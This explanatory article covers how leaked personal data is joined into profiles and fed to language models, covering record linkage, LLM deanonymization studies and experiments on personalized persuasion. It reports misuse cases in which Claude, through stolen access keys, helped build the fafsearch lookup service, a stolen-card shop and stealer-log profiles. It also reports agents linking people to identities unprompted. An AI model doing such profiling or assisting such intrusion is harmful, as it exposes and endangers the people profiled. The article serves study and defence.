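# Leaked Personal Data and Targeted Persuasion by Language Models

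## What leaked personal data is and how it reaches a language model

Leaked personal data are records about identifiable people that someone took or exposed without permission and that outsiders now hold and may sell, trade or publish. Most of the records come from ordinary business, such as a phone contract, a cruise booking or a driving licence shown at a car-rental desk. Criminals used such data to break into accounts and impersonate banks long before large language models existed. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which writes fluent prose on request) lets them produce writing at low cost. If they give the model half a page of facts about someone, it can write a letter tailored to that person, and they can repeat this for others in the data.

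Much of the harm is *phishing*, in which someone sends deceptive messages that appear to come from a trusted party so that the recipient gives up a password, opens a harmful file or sends money. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing uses a message written for one recipient. *Personalization*, which means changing a message according to facts about its recipient, is not criminal in itself. Shops personalize messages using purchase histories, and political campaigns use voter files. It is still unclear how much a stolen fact adds to a message that a good model could make plausible without it. Researchers have mostly had to study this indirectly, through experiments on public or volunteered data, because few ethics boards would let them contact strangers using stolen information about them.

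### The kinds of leaked data

Customer databases are the most familiar kind of leaked personal data. In April 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters published 8.7 million records from the cruise operator Carnival, with names, email addresses, dates of birth and loyalty-programme details. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their email address has appeared in a breach, watched the file spread to hacking forums, Telegram channels and presumably more private places (*1,000 Data Breaches Later, the Disclosure Lag is Worse Than Ever*, Hunt, 2026). Carnival notified its customers on 27 May, 33 days after publication, when it was too late for anyone to retrieve the copies. Another leak that spring, from the clothing retailer Zara, was much smaller but contained order numbers and customer-support records, which show what people bought and what they complained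 about.

A leaked scan of a driving licence can reveal where a person was on a certain day, and sometimes who was with them, as well as their face, address and birth date. At the end of August 2026, a new criminal service called Nexus offered scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the seller gave away the journalist's own licence as a free sample. His record held six images, with the front and back each scanned in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light, and each file name included a date and time. Krebs then looked up friends and relatives with their consent and found nine, all of whom confirmed that they had been travelling on or very near the date of their scans. His mother's scan and his own were a few seconds apart because they had handed their licences to the same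 car-rental clerk.

A *stealer log* is the set of passwords, cookies and files that malicious software copied from one infected device. Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), the European police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, lists session cookies, device settings, bookmarks and browsing history among the contents. A session cookie keeps a user signed in to a website, so a thief who holds a valid one may be able to enter the account without the password. Someone who plans to write to the victim may find the list of websites more useful than the cookies, because it can show where the victim banks, which employer's systems they log in to and which clinic or dating site they have an account with.

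Compiled password lists are cruder, because each row reveals little about a person beyond an email address and how they choose passwords. Their makers combine email addresses and passwords from many older breaches and resell them to people who try each pair on other websites, since so many users reuse passwords. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* describes processing one such collection, which had 1,957,476,021 distinct addresses and 1.3 billion distinct passwords.

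Private messages are traded less often and are more intimate, and they also expose people who never used the service that leaked. In December 2026, a rival forum published data from the hacking forum BreachForums, including 711,000 email addresses. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* notes that some belonged to people whose details only appeared in other people's posts and private messages. Chatbot histories belong in the same category, because people type symptoms, debts, quarrels and drafts of difficult letters into chatbots, and many services keep the transcripts. Europol's list of goods on criminal markets has no separate entry for messages or chatbot transcripts, but it includes stolen logins for web services, which give access to any history saved in the account. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Get Ready for a Catastrophic Leak That Reveals All Your Messages*, warns of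 a widespread leak of email, messages, and health and banking records, but does not report one that has happened.

Personal facts also reach strangers by lawful routes. Public data are facts that a person or an authority has made available to anyone, such as those in a professional profile or a company register. The term "data broker" usually means a firm that compiles facts about people and sells them lawfully, under rules that vary by country. Europol also uses it for criminals who deal in breached files, but "reseller" is a less ambiguous word for them. The same home address may appear in a property register, a broker's file and a stolen customer list. A leak can also add facts that a person shared with one organization and expected to stay there, such as an order number, a complaint, a password or a passport scan.

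The distinction between leaked and scraped data is not always clear. In August 2026 someone posted 7.3 million rows of account data from the website Chess.com, including 4.6 million email addresses along with usernames, names and countries. Have I Been Pwned's *Chess.com (2026) Data Breach* attributes the data to scraping, the automated collection of information that a website displays or returns to visitors, and reports that 99% of the addresses had appeared in earlier breaches. This overlap would be expected if the scraper had checked a list of already leaked addresses for Chess.com accounts and added the account details to those that matched.

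### How large the stock is

The closest thing to a public tally of leaked personal data is the counter on the front page of Have I Been Pwned. On 21 November 2026 it listed 1,054 breached sites and 17,862,709,990 email addresses. That is more than twice the number of people alive, so the total must include many people several times, through several addresses or several breaches. It also misses a good deal, because it counts only email addresses and so leaves out any licence scan or identity number leaked without one.

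Two discoveries from November 2026 show how much personal data a single collection can hold. *Two exposed databases held over 3.5 billion records* (Arntz, 2026) describes a database that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found open on the internet without a password. It held about 2 billion login records in 8,471 folders, some with cookies and what looked like autofill and cryptocurrency-wallet data. Separately, the researcher Greg Pollock found a server with almost 1.64 billion records on people in mainland China, including 11 million student enrolment records. Some of the student records linked a child's name to a school, a class and a parent's contact details. Neither researcher could identify the owner.

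Headline figures of this sort count rows, so they are a poor guide to how many people are affected. Hunt's *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")* examines a collection that newspapers had presented as a record breach of 16 billion passwords. The collection combined stealer logs from many infected machines, and Hunt obtained about 17% of it, or 2.7 billion rows. Each row lists an email address, a password and a website, so a person with a hundred saved logins can fill a hundred rows. Rows also recur within and across files. After Hunt removed the repeats and the rows he could not parse, 325 million distinct entries remained. The whole corpus contained 109 million distinct email addresses, of which 96% were already in his service. The other 4.4 million were new, about one for every 600 rows.

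Recycling on this scale happens both by accident and as a business practice. Europol reports that many sellers overstate what they have, and that some offerings are fake or come from outdated leaks that sellers advertise to attract attention. New data keeps arriving, but it can be hard to tell how much of any delivery is new. Have I Been Pwned's *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026) records another accumulated set with 56 million distinct addresses.

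Counting distinct identifiers is a better way to estimate how many people a leak affects than counting rows. The Chinese server held at least 840 million different national identity numbers. Since each person has one, that is close to a count of people, equal to about three in every five inhabitants, though some of the holders may have died. Estimates can still differ widely. After Krebs traced the licence scans to the verification company IDScan, the company put the number of affected people at 13 to 15 million, a tenth of what the sellers advertised. Whittaker (2026) notes in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that the estimate is preliminary, that IDScan did not explain how it reached the figure, and that the company had not seen the full set because access required payment. Krebs's blank search of the service had returned some 11.5 million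 pages of about 15 results each, which fits the sellers' total for documents of all types. Repeated scans of the same people would explain part of the difference. To explain all of it, there would have to be an average of ten or more scans per person, which seems a lot, so the company's number may well rise.

When the same email address appears in several leaks, someone counting victims should count it only once, but someone building a *profile*, the joined and summarized facts about one person, can use it to link new facts to that person. Have I Been Pwned already had 85% of the addresses in the Carnival file, but for most of those people, the cruise history and loyalty status listed with the address were probably new to the criminals who downloaded it.

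### Which facts expire

A leaked password stops working once its owner changes it, but people don't always do so. Hunt asked a handful of his subscribers about the passwords listed for them in the compiled list of 2 billion addresses. Several recognized one they had last used at least ten years earlier. One man found both an old password and his current one, which was the old one with two exclamation marks added. Another subscriber's leaked password was still in use on active accounts. Hunt and some subscribers also found passwords they did not recognize, so a profile built from such lists will contain some false information. The sample is too small to show how common each case is, but it does show that a mostly outdated list can still contain working passwords.

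A leaked card number is usable only until the card expires or the bank replaces it after a fraud. Session cookies expire too, although Europol observes that they often stay valid for an extended period even when the user is away. Phone numbers and home addresses often stay accurate for years, until people change numbers or move. A birth date lasts for life, and a Chinese identity number, which contains the birth date, normally does too. A licence number may change on renewal in some places, but the holder's face changes slowly, and the record of where the licence was on a given day does not change.

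Leaked data becomes useless for logging in to accounts much faster than it becomes useless for writing persuasive messages. A thief needs a current password to log in, but an old one may be enough to make a message believable, since a recipient who sees their password from 2014 will recognize it and may not ask whether it still works. Past purchases, former employers, old addresses and relatives' names also remain true as history. Most advice after a breach is to change the password, which addresses account access rather than persuasion.

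### How a record reaches a model

A language model can write about a person it learned nothing about in training, because the user can supply the facts in its input. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the model's parameters, which training has fixed, and on the text in its input, called the *prompt*. *Prompt conditioning* means steering the output through the prompt, without changing the model. In symbols, a model with parameters θ draws a message *m* from a distribution p<sub>θ</sub>(*m* | *i*, *r*), where *i* is the instruction and *r* is the profile. To write to somebody else, the sender replaces *r* and leaves *i* and θ unchanged.

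Because the leaked record arrives in the prompt, the leak can be a day old, far newer than anything in the training text. An ordinary database search finds the rows about one person, and only those go into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to read billions of rows. Removing every stolen record from the training data would not prevent this use of leaked data. (Models can also repeat personal details memorized in training, but that is a separate privacy problem with its own remedies.) The developer can notice the leaked data only when the prompt reaches its servers. This doesn't happen with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement.

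There is less public evidence of criminals putting stolen data into language models than of the thefts themselves. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that generative AI lets criminal networks outside the EU easily personalize their stories and quickly target EU citizens, for example by impersonating bank helpdesks and police officers. Its chapter on fraud does not trace any particular stolen record into a model. This is unsurprising, because the victim sees only the message, and only the sender and whoever runs the model have the prompt.

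### Four uses of a personal fact

A deceptive sender can use a fact about a person in four ways. One is to choose whom to approach. The sender may pick someone because of their age, location or login for an investment account before writing the message, and the message need not mention that fact.

A personal fact can also prove, or seem to prove, that the sender is genuine. A caller who knows a customer's order number seems to be from the shop, because the customer assumes only the shop could know it. Leaked data should have their clearest advantage over public data here, since a fact that anyone can look up proves very little. Secrecy matters much less when the sender uses a fact to choose the argument, tone or offer most likely to persuade the recipient. For example, knowing that someone is interested in sailing is just as useful whether it comes from a public page or a stolen file. The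 remaining use is to threaten exposure, which requires a fact the person would pay to keep private, or a convincing pretence of having one.

Europol's 2025 assessment similarly reports that fraudsters use age, interests and location to profile targets and make their own stories more credible, and that extortionists collect home addresses and details about relatives as leverage. A single record may serve several purposes. A time-stamped scan from a cannabis dispensary (Nexus also had dispensary cards) might work as both proof and a threat, while the Carnival loyalty record would work well as proof but hardly at all as a threat.

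These four uses recur in the experiments, the criminal cases and the defences, but a result about one may not apply to another. For example, an experiment that matches political arguments to a reader's age measures the arguments' appeal, not how the reader would respond to a stranger who quotes their passport number.

### From theft to payment

Making money from stolen data takes five steps: obtaining the data, joining the records that describe the same person, writing the message, delivering it, and cashing out. Different people can carry out different steps. Europol describes a market in which specialists steal, resell and exploit data, and a buyer can enter at almost any point.

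Obtaining the data can be very simple. In 2026 a hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from the Dutch telephone company Odido by calling a customer-support agent and using a fake login page. Hunt, quoted in Whittaker's *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal* (2026), says the attack involved no AI. People can also buy data by subscribing to channels that distribute stealer logs, at prices that Europol puts between tens and hundreds of dollars.

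Joining files takes more care, because they may spell a name differently or give an old address, though some sellers have already joined them. The Chinese server combined identity, education, telecommunications, payment and business records, apparently to run an illicit lookup service. The language model is most directly involved in the writing, when it receives the data through the prompt.

Criminals need accounts and phone numbers that won't reveal who they are, so they rent SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards and send calls and texts through them. According to Europol's 2026 assessment, one network that police broke up in October 2025 had at least 1,200 of these devices and 40,000 cards, and had helped customers create more than 49 million online accounts. Phishing messages can arrive soon after a data theft. Customers of the online bank Revolut received phishing texts within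 days of a breach that exposed identity documents and selfies, as Ahmed reported in *Revolut Customers Targeted by Phishing Campaign After Data Breach* (2026), although timing alone does not prove that the senders used the stolen data.

Cashing out means turning a victim's response into money the criminal can spend. Fraudsters open accounts at online banks that sign up new customers quickly, and launderers move cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another or pool it with other people's to hide where it came from. Even when writing the messages costs almost nothing, criminals still have to pay for bank accounts, SIM cards and laundering. Europol finds that fraudsters often sell the personal data after the scheme, and other criminals then target the same people again.

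## Joining leaked records into a profile of one person

A single leaked row usually reveals little. A cruise company's file may give a birth date and a loyalty status, a phone company's file may give an address and a bank account, and a stealer log may list websites. To combine these into a profile, someone has to decide which rows describe the same person. Statisticians call this task *record linkage*, and health researchers and census offices use it to combine files that don't share ID numbers.

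Two files are easy to join when they share an identifier such as an email address or a national identity number. A database program can match records on that identifier with few errors. But people use several email addresses, driving licences don't show one, and files from different industries often have no identifier in common. Whoever joins them then has to match names, dates and postal addresses, which different people may share and which clerks and customers often mistype.

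### Making the fields comparable

Linkage starts with *normalization*, which means rewriting every field in one standard form, because files can record the same information differently. The same phone number may have a country code in one file and a leading zero in another. Names may appear without accents, in a different order or as nicknames, and 03/04 can mean a date in March or April. Identity numbers are easier to normalize than names because they have a fixed length and many include a check digit that helps detect typing errors. A Chinese identity number also contains the birth date, so a file of these numbers provides birth dates even if it has no column for them.

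The program then compares records field by field. It can require exact matches or count near matches, such as Meyer and Meier, as partial agreement. Two files of 20 million rows each make 400 trillion pairs, which is too many to compare, so linkage programs first group records that share a value, such as birth year, and compare only within each group. If one record has the wrong birth year, the program misses the true match, so programs usually repeat the comparison with a different grouping.

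### How much each agreement is worth

Two records that agree on the surname Smith might easily belong to different people, while two that agree on a very rare surname probably don't. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard way of turning this intuition into a score. It needs two numbers for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and make typing errors. The other, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe two different people. A field that agrees adds the weight

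log<sub>2</sub>(*m*/*u*)

to the score, and a field that differs adds log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds that the two records belong together.

Suppose someone holds a record about one person and searches for that person in a file covering all 20 million inhabitants of a country. Before any comparison, the odds that a given row is the right one are about one to 20 million. To reach even odds, the evidence must multiply them by 20 million, which takes about 24.3 bits (log<sub>2</sub>(20,000,000)). The values below are illustrative. The *u* for birth dates is calculated as if all dates over 70 years were equally common, and the *u* for postcodes as if all 6,000 postcodes were equally common.

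| Field | *m* | *u* | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 1/1,000 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/25,550 | +14.6 | −4.3 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 1/6,000 | +12.2 | −2.3 |

A match on surname and birth date gives about 24.5 bits of evidence. In a population of 20 million, about 0.8 strangers would be expected to share both details by coincidence, while the right person's row agrees on both with a probability of about 0.9. A matching row therefore has about a 54% chance of being the right one. If the postcode also agrees, the total rises to almost 37 bits and the odds to about 5,500 to one.

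If the person has moved and the postcode differs, the chance drops to about 19%. It recovers if the searcher also has an older leak with the previous address, because the old postcode can then match the old record. Accumulating leaks therefore helps link records even when the addresses are out of date.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that two different people who agree on one field are no more likely to agree on another. Relatives break this assumption because they often share both a surname and a postcode. The example also assumes that the person is in the file. If there were only a 50% chance that they were, the odds at every step would be halved. Linkage programs usually set two thresholds, accepting pairs above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one, and leaving the rest for a human clerk to decide.

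### Lookup services and who can build them

People could join leaked records before language models, and free linkage software exists. Most of the work is cleaning the files, because each leak has its own columns, date formats and errors, and someone has to write code to handle them. A model that writes code can do much of that work.

The best-documented example is fafsearch, a search service that one French-speaking person built in the spring of 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the builder broke into the systems of political parties, media and think tanks, using Claude through stolen access keys. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with people's political opinions from a campaign-management platform, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Fafsearch then cross-referenced this data with older leaks.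 It had code to import new files, normalize identity and phone numbers, and rank the results. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. Visitors to its dark-web pages could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

Joining the older leaks to a list of the movement's members produced a new and more dangerous kind of record, one that showed both a person's membership and their health identifier. *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (Loupia, 2026) identifies the movement as the French far right. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) describes what appears to be the same operation and reports that at least one Chinese AI system also helped to collect and sort the data. Paquette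 leaves open whether one hacker or a team was responsible, whereas Anthropic attributes the whole platform to one person.

The second service, Soraki, was a business run by another French speaker, whom Anthropic suspects of being an affiliate of ShinyHunters, the group that published the Carnival records. Soraki combined several French breach datasets, including about 400,000 telecom records with bank account numbers, into one searchable database. It also supplied the data for a shop that sold stolen payment-card records through the messaging app Telegram. The operator used Claude to help develop the shop. Its listings included the cardholder's personal details and issuing bank, and a map showed where the victims lived. A buyer could use this information to impersonate a victim's bank and read out the victim's address.

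Neither case shows how much the model contributed. Anthropic could see the conversations in which its users built these tools, but it does not report how many of the links were correct or how long a competent programmer would have needed without help. A number of other search services of this kind exist, and in France people call them "lookups". *Zoom sur les « lookups », ces moteurs où finissent les données piratées* (Loupia, 2026) describes how typing a name, email address or phone number into one brings up a home address, a bank account or a social security number. In June 2026 the French digital minister reported one to prosecutors, as the minister confirmed to RTL (*Un moteur de recherche en libre accès divulgue des millions de données*, 2026). By October, according to RTL's *Vos données personnelles accessibles en deux clics* (2026), lookups were spreading from the dark web and specialized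 apps to the ordinary web.

This spread may matter more than any model's coding skills to someone who only wants to write to a victim. A fraudster with access to a lookup can type in a name, get the already joined record, and paste it into a prompt.

### Profiles from a single infected device

A stealer log needs little linkage because all its records come from one device, although several people may share a family computer. Finding out what the owner is like can mean reading through thousands of web addresses, a tedious task that language models are good at.

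Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a user who had Claude build a profile of a person's behaviour from leaked log files. The user connected Claude to the files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to outside files and programs. Claude sorted the websites the person had visited into categories such as social networks and games, and ranked the person's interests by how often they visited each site. The user then showed off the system on a Russian-speaking hacking forum.

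Anthropic does not say how many victims there were or link any later fraud to these profiles, so the case shows that criminals were interested in the method in 2025 but reveals little about what they gained from it. A ranked list of a person's interests would mainly help a sender choose whom to approach and what to offer. It would be almost useless for making a message seem genuine because a real bank, for example, would not know which games its customers play.

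### Traits that nobody wrote down

Models can also extract facts that a text implies but does not state, which researchers call *attribute inference*. For example, a forum user might complain that the tram was late on the way to a night shift on the ward, and mention in February that their daughter has just started school. The user has not named a city, job or age. But school years begin around then in Australia, where Melbourne has by far the largest tram network, and a parent who works nights on a ward and has a child in the first year of school is quite likely to be a nurse in their thirties.

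Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) that language models could infer a person's location, occupation and income with high accuracy. A year later, Yuntao Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating model-based agents that collected sensitive traits from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues summarize this work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and agree with Staab's team that language models made such profiling cheaper. A skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues, but an investigator's time is expensive, so few people were worth investigating.

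These experiments used public posts. Private messages, customer support complaints and chatbot histories probably contain more clues, because their writers weren't addressing the public. If so, the published accuracy figures may understate what a model could infer from a leaked mailbox, although leaked text also tends to include many receipts and newsletters.

### Matching accounts that share no identifier

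Inferred traits can also be used to link records. Lermen and colleagues used them to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts (*deanonymization*). They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), misidentified 25, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

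In a larger test, the team matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, following the same order of steps as ordinary record linkage. In place of normalization, a model summarized each account's posts in a short biography. A similarity search then cut the 89,000 candidates to a shortlist of 100, much as grouping does. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the most likely candidate or none, and GPT-5.2 checked the choice and gave a confidence score, so the models also replaced the clerk who reviews doubtful pairs.

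Researchers judge such attacks by *recall*, the share of the people who could be found that the attacker matches correctly, and *precision*, the share of the attacker's answers that are right. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the full method reached 45.1% recall, compared with 4.4% for the similarity search alone and 0.1% for an older statistical technique adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model reason about the shortlist.

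Matching became only gradually harder as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The number of shared facts mattered much more, because each one adds bits of identifying information, much as a surname or postcode does. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit's film forums by splitting each user's posts into two artificial accounts. They could match 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

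All these tests assumed that every person had a match somewhere among the candidates. A real attacker often can't know that. If π is the share of people who do have a match, then

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*A*)

where *T* is the share of matchable people whom the attacker gets right, *F* the share of matchable people for whom the attacker picks the wrong candidate, and *A* the share of unmatchable people for whom the attacker names anyone at all. When π is small, almost everything depends on *A*. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

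That calculation is somewhat doubtful. To reach 90% precision under those conditions, *A* would have to be about one in a million, but the team measured it on only 5,000 unmatchable accounts. The result must therefore depend on the team having seen no false alarms in that sample. If the true rate were one in 10,000, which a sample of 5,000 could easily miss, wrong names would outnumber right ones by about eleven to one. The results for people known to be in the pool are much more reliable.

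For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 fictional interview transcripts based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then asked 15 configurations of current models to name the person behind each one. The five best, which included the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, each identified the person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the transcripts. Without web search, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Removing names and other obvious identifiers helped little. In a sample of 143 transcripts that at least one model had solved before the removal, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% afterward.

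People who introduce themselves publicly on Reddit are easier to identify than most. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymized interviews with professionals about their use of AI, conducted by Anthropic, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one for Reddit users, because they used a smaller model and had no list of true identities to check against. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the share of ordinary people a model can identify from an anonymous conversation is closer to a few percent than to half.

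Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless analysis without being asked to, and did so more often when asked. In the version of the Netflix problem with the fewest known ratings, their agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The classical method was already fairly good here because film ratings come as tidy tables. Language models have a much larger advantage on free text.

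Most leaked records already include a name or an email address, so much of the data can be linked to a person without deanonymization by text. When a forum's user table leaks, anyone can search for a pseudonymous user's email address in other leaks and find the name there, without a language model. Deanonymization by text is useful for the remaining cases, such as chat logs under a nickname or a throwaway address that appears nowhere else. It also lets someone with a leaked customer record add that person's anonymous posts to the profile, and those posts may be the most personal part of it.

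### Wrong people, old facts and inventions

Telling apart people who share a name is a long-standing problem in linkage. Many leaked files lack a birth date, and in the illustrative country of 20 million, a surname and postcode would match about three unrelated people by chance. The real number would be higher because relatives live together. A father and son with the same name and address can be nearly impossible to tell apart without a birth date.

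Matching mistakes also spread. If a program links record A to B because of a shared family email address, and B to C because of a phone number, it may merge a husband and wife into one profile with two jobs and two birth dates. The program will then add every later leaked record that matches either of them to the same profile.

Records correctly linked to one person can still be out of date. A profile might include an address from 2019 and an employer from 2022, and a summary that drops the dates makes both look current. A careful user could tell the model to keep the dates, but sellers of old data have reason to remove them.

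Language models add errors of their own, and an inference can look exactly like a recorded fact once it is in a profile. If a model infers ten traits with 90% accuracy each, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A model may also explain away evidence against its conclusion. When Wen and Li replaced true details in the transcripts with false ones, several models identified the contradictions but treated them as transcription noise and kept their original candidate. When the right person had appeared in the search results but the model gave another answer, that answer named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

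A model's stated confidence can help filter out such errors, but how well this works depends on the model. For the six strongest configurations with web search, Wen and Li found that 89% to 97% of high-confidence answers were right. Without search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash gave far fewer high-confidence answers and stayed about as precise. DeepSeek-V4 Flash instead labelled 60.5% of its candidates as high-confidence, up from 14.9%, and the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%.

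How much an error matters to the attacker depends on what the profile is for. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages can tolerate the wrong town in a fifth of them, although a wrong detail offered as proof may make the recipient suspicious. The fraudster may not need many details, since longer profiles did not help in phishing experiments. On a site like fafsearch, a bad match harms the person misidentified. Someone who shares a member's name and birth date appears there as part of a political movement they never joined, and may not find out until somebody comes to their home.

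## Whether personal data makes a model's arguments more persuasive

Someone with a profile of a person can ask a model to choose the argument most likely to persuade that person. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well this works by giving models facts about volunteers and measuring changes in their opinions, donations or responses to advertisements. These experiments cover only one of the four uses of a personal fact, which is choosing the argument, tone or offer.

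A message can persuade people without any personal data, so researchers have to separate two effects. To measure the effect of the message itself, they compare people who read a generic message with a control group who read none. To measure the extra effect of the data, they compare people who read a personalized message with people who read a generic one by the same model. In terms of average opinions,

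personalized − control = (generic − control) + (personalized − generic)

Only the last term matters to someone deciding whether stolen data would improve their arguments. The best-known figure in this field measures something else.

### A debate experiment and its correction

That figure comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people in the United States each debate a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, in writing for about ten minutes. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

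Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the six facts than when it was a human without them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 26.0% to 160.7%. The first version of the work, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had 820 participants and reported an increase of 81.7%.

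This comparison changes two things, because it replaces a human with a model and also adds personal data. GPT-4 without the data had 21.9% higher odds than a human, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, gives about 1.487, so adding the data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%. The article originally described this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, and the p-value is 0.07, which means that a difference at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the data had no effect. That is above the usual 5% threshold, and the team now accepts that its comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data cannot establish a benefit from personalization.

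*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) appeared the month after the correction but still repeats the mistaken reading, giving 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

### Odds ratios and percentage points

An 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement raises the share of people who agree by less than 81.2%. If a share *s* of people agree with a statement, the odds of agreement are *s*/(1 − *s*). Suppose that 30% of people agree after debating a human. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.429. Raising them by 81.2% gives about 0.777, which converts back to a share of 0.777/1.777, or 43.7%, a gain of 13.7 percentage points. The gain would be smaller if very few people, or nearly everyone, agreed after debating a human.

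| Share agreeing at first | Share if the odds rise by 81.2% | Share if the odds rise by 48.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| 30% | 43.7% | 38.9% |
| 50% | 64.4% | 59.8% |
| 90% | 94.2% | 93.0% |

The right-hand column shows the estimated gain from the personal data alone. With a starting share of 30%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 19.4, so the experiment is compatible with either no gain or a very large one.

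In larger experiments, percentage points usually measure how far people's average opinion moves on a scale from 0 to 100. A five-point effect could mean that everyone moved by five points, or that one person in ten moved by 50. Salvi and colleagues also report a result that is easier to compare with these. On their scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 of a step further than a human did. Because the scale spans four steps, this equals nine points out of 100. It still combines the effect of the model with that of the data.

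### Advertisements matched to personality

The strongest claims for personalization come from psychologists who used personality traits instead of demographic facts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 participants. GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT, both long superseded, wrote messages for people with particular traits. Participants filled in questionnaires on traits such as extraversion, or on their moral values and politics, and judged the messages. Of the 33 effects the team tested, 20 were significant in the expected direction.

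Most of these tests compared a matched message with one written for a different kind of person. For example, an extravert might compare an iPhone advertisement for outgoing people with one for quiet people. If the extravert prefers the first, the match may have helped, or the mismatch may have put them off, in which case a generic advertisement might do just as well. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and addressed it in their last experiment by including generic advertisements.

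For that experiment, the researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had and told the model each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The interval around this figure is very wide, from about $5 to $230. For a pair of sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not significant. Participants only stated these amounts and did not have to pay them.

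In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also tailored political advertisements to personality in four studies. Salvi and colleagues describe the tailored versions as slightly more persuasive than the generic ones.

### Larger experiments on political opinions

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test, with 8,587 Americans, for *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). In July 2023 they had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four policy questions, including sanctions on China and support for NATO. About two-thirds of the participants read a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, drawn from a list of ten that included age, occupation, religion, party and location. The rest read a generic message,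 a message tailored to false facts, or nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 to use the facts when choosing its arguments but never to mention them.

Tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones overall, and on two of the four questions they were less persuasive. On China sanctions, the generic message moved opinions by 11.94 points, compared with 7.29 for the tailored messages. On NATO, the figures were 8.37 and 5.62. Each additional fact given to the model added an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

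Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with newer versions of GPT-4. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on political topics in schools with 1,819. The model always argued against the participant's existing view. It used a single generic message, a single message tailored to the demographic and political answers the participant gave at the start of the survey, or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. They also asked participants whether they would vote for a candidate who took the model's position. The messages increased stated support for such a candidate about as much as they moved opinions, but the tailored message had no clear advantage on either measure.

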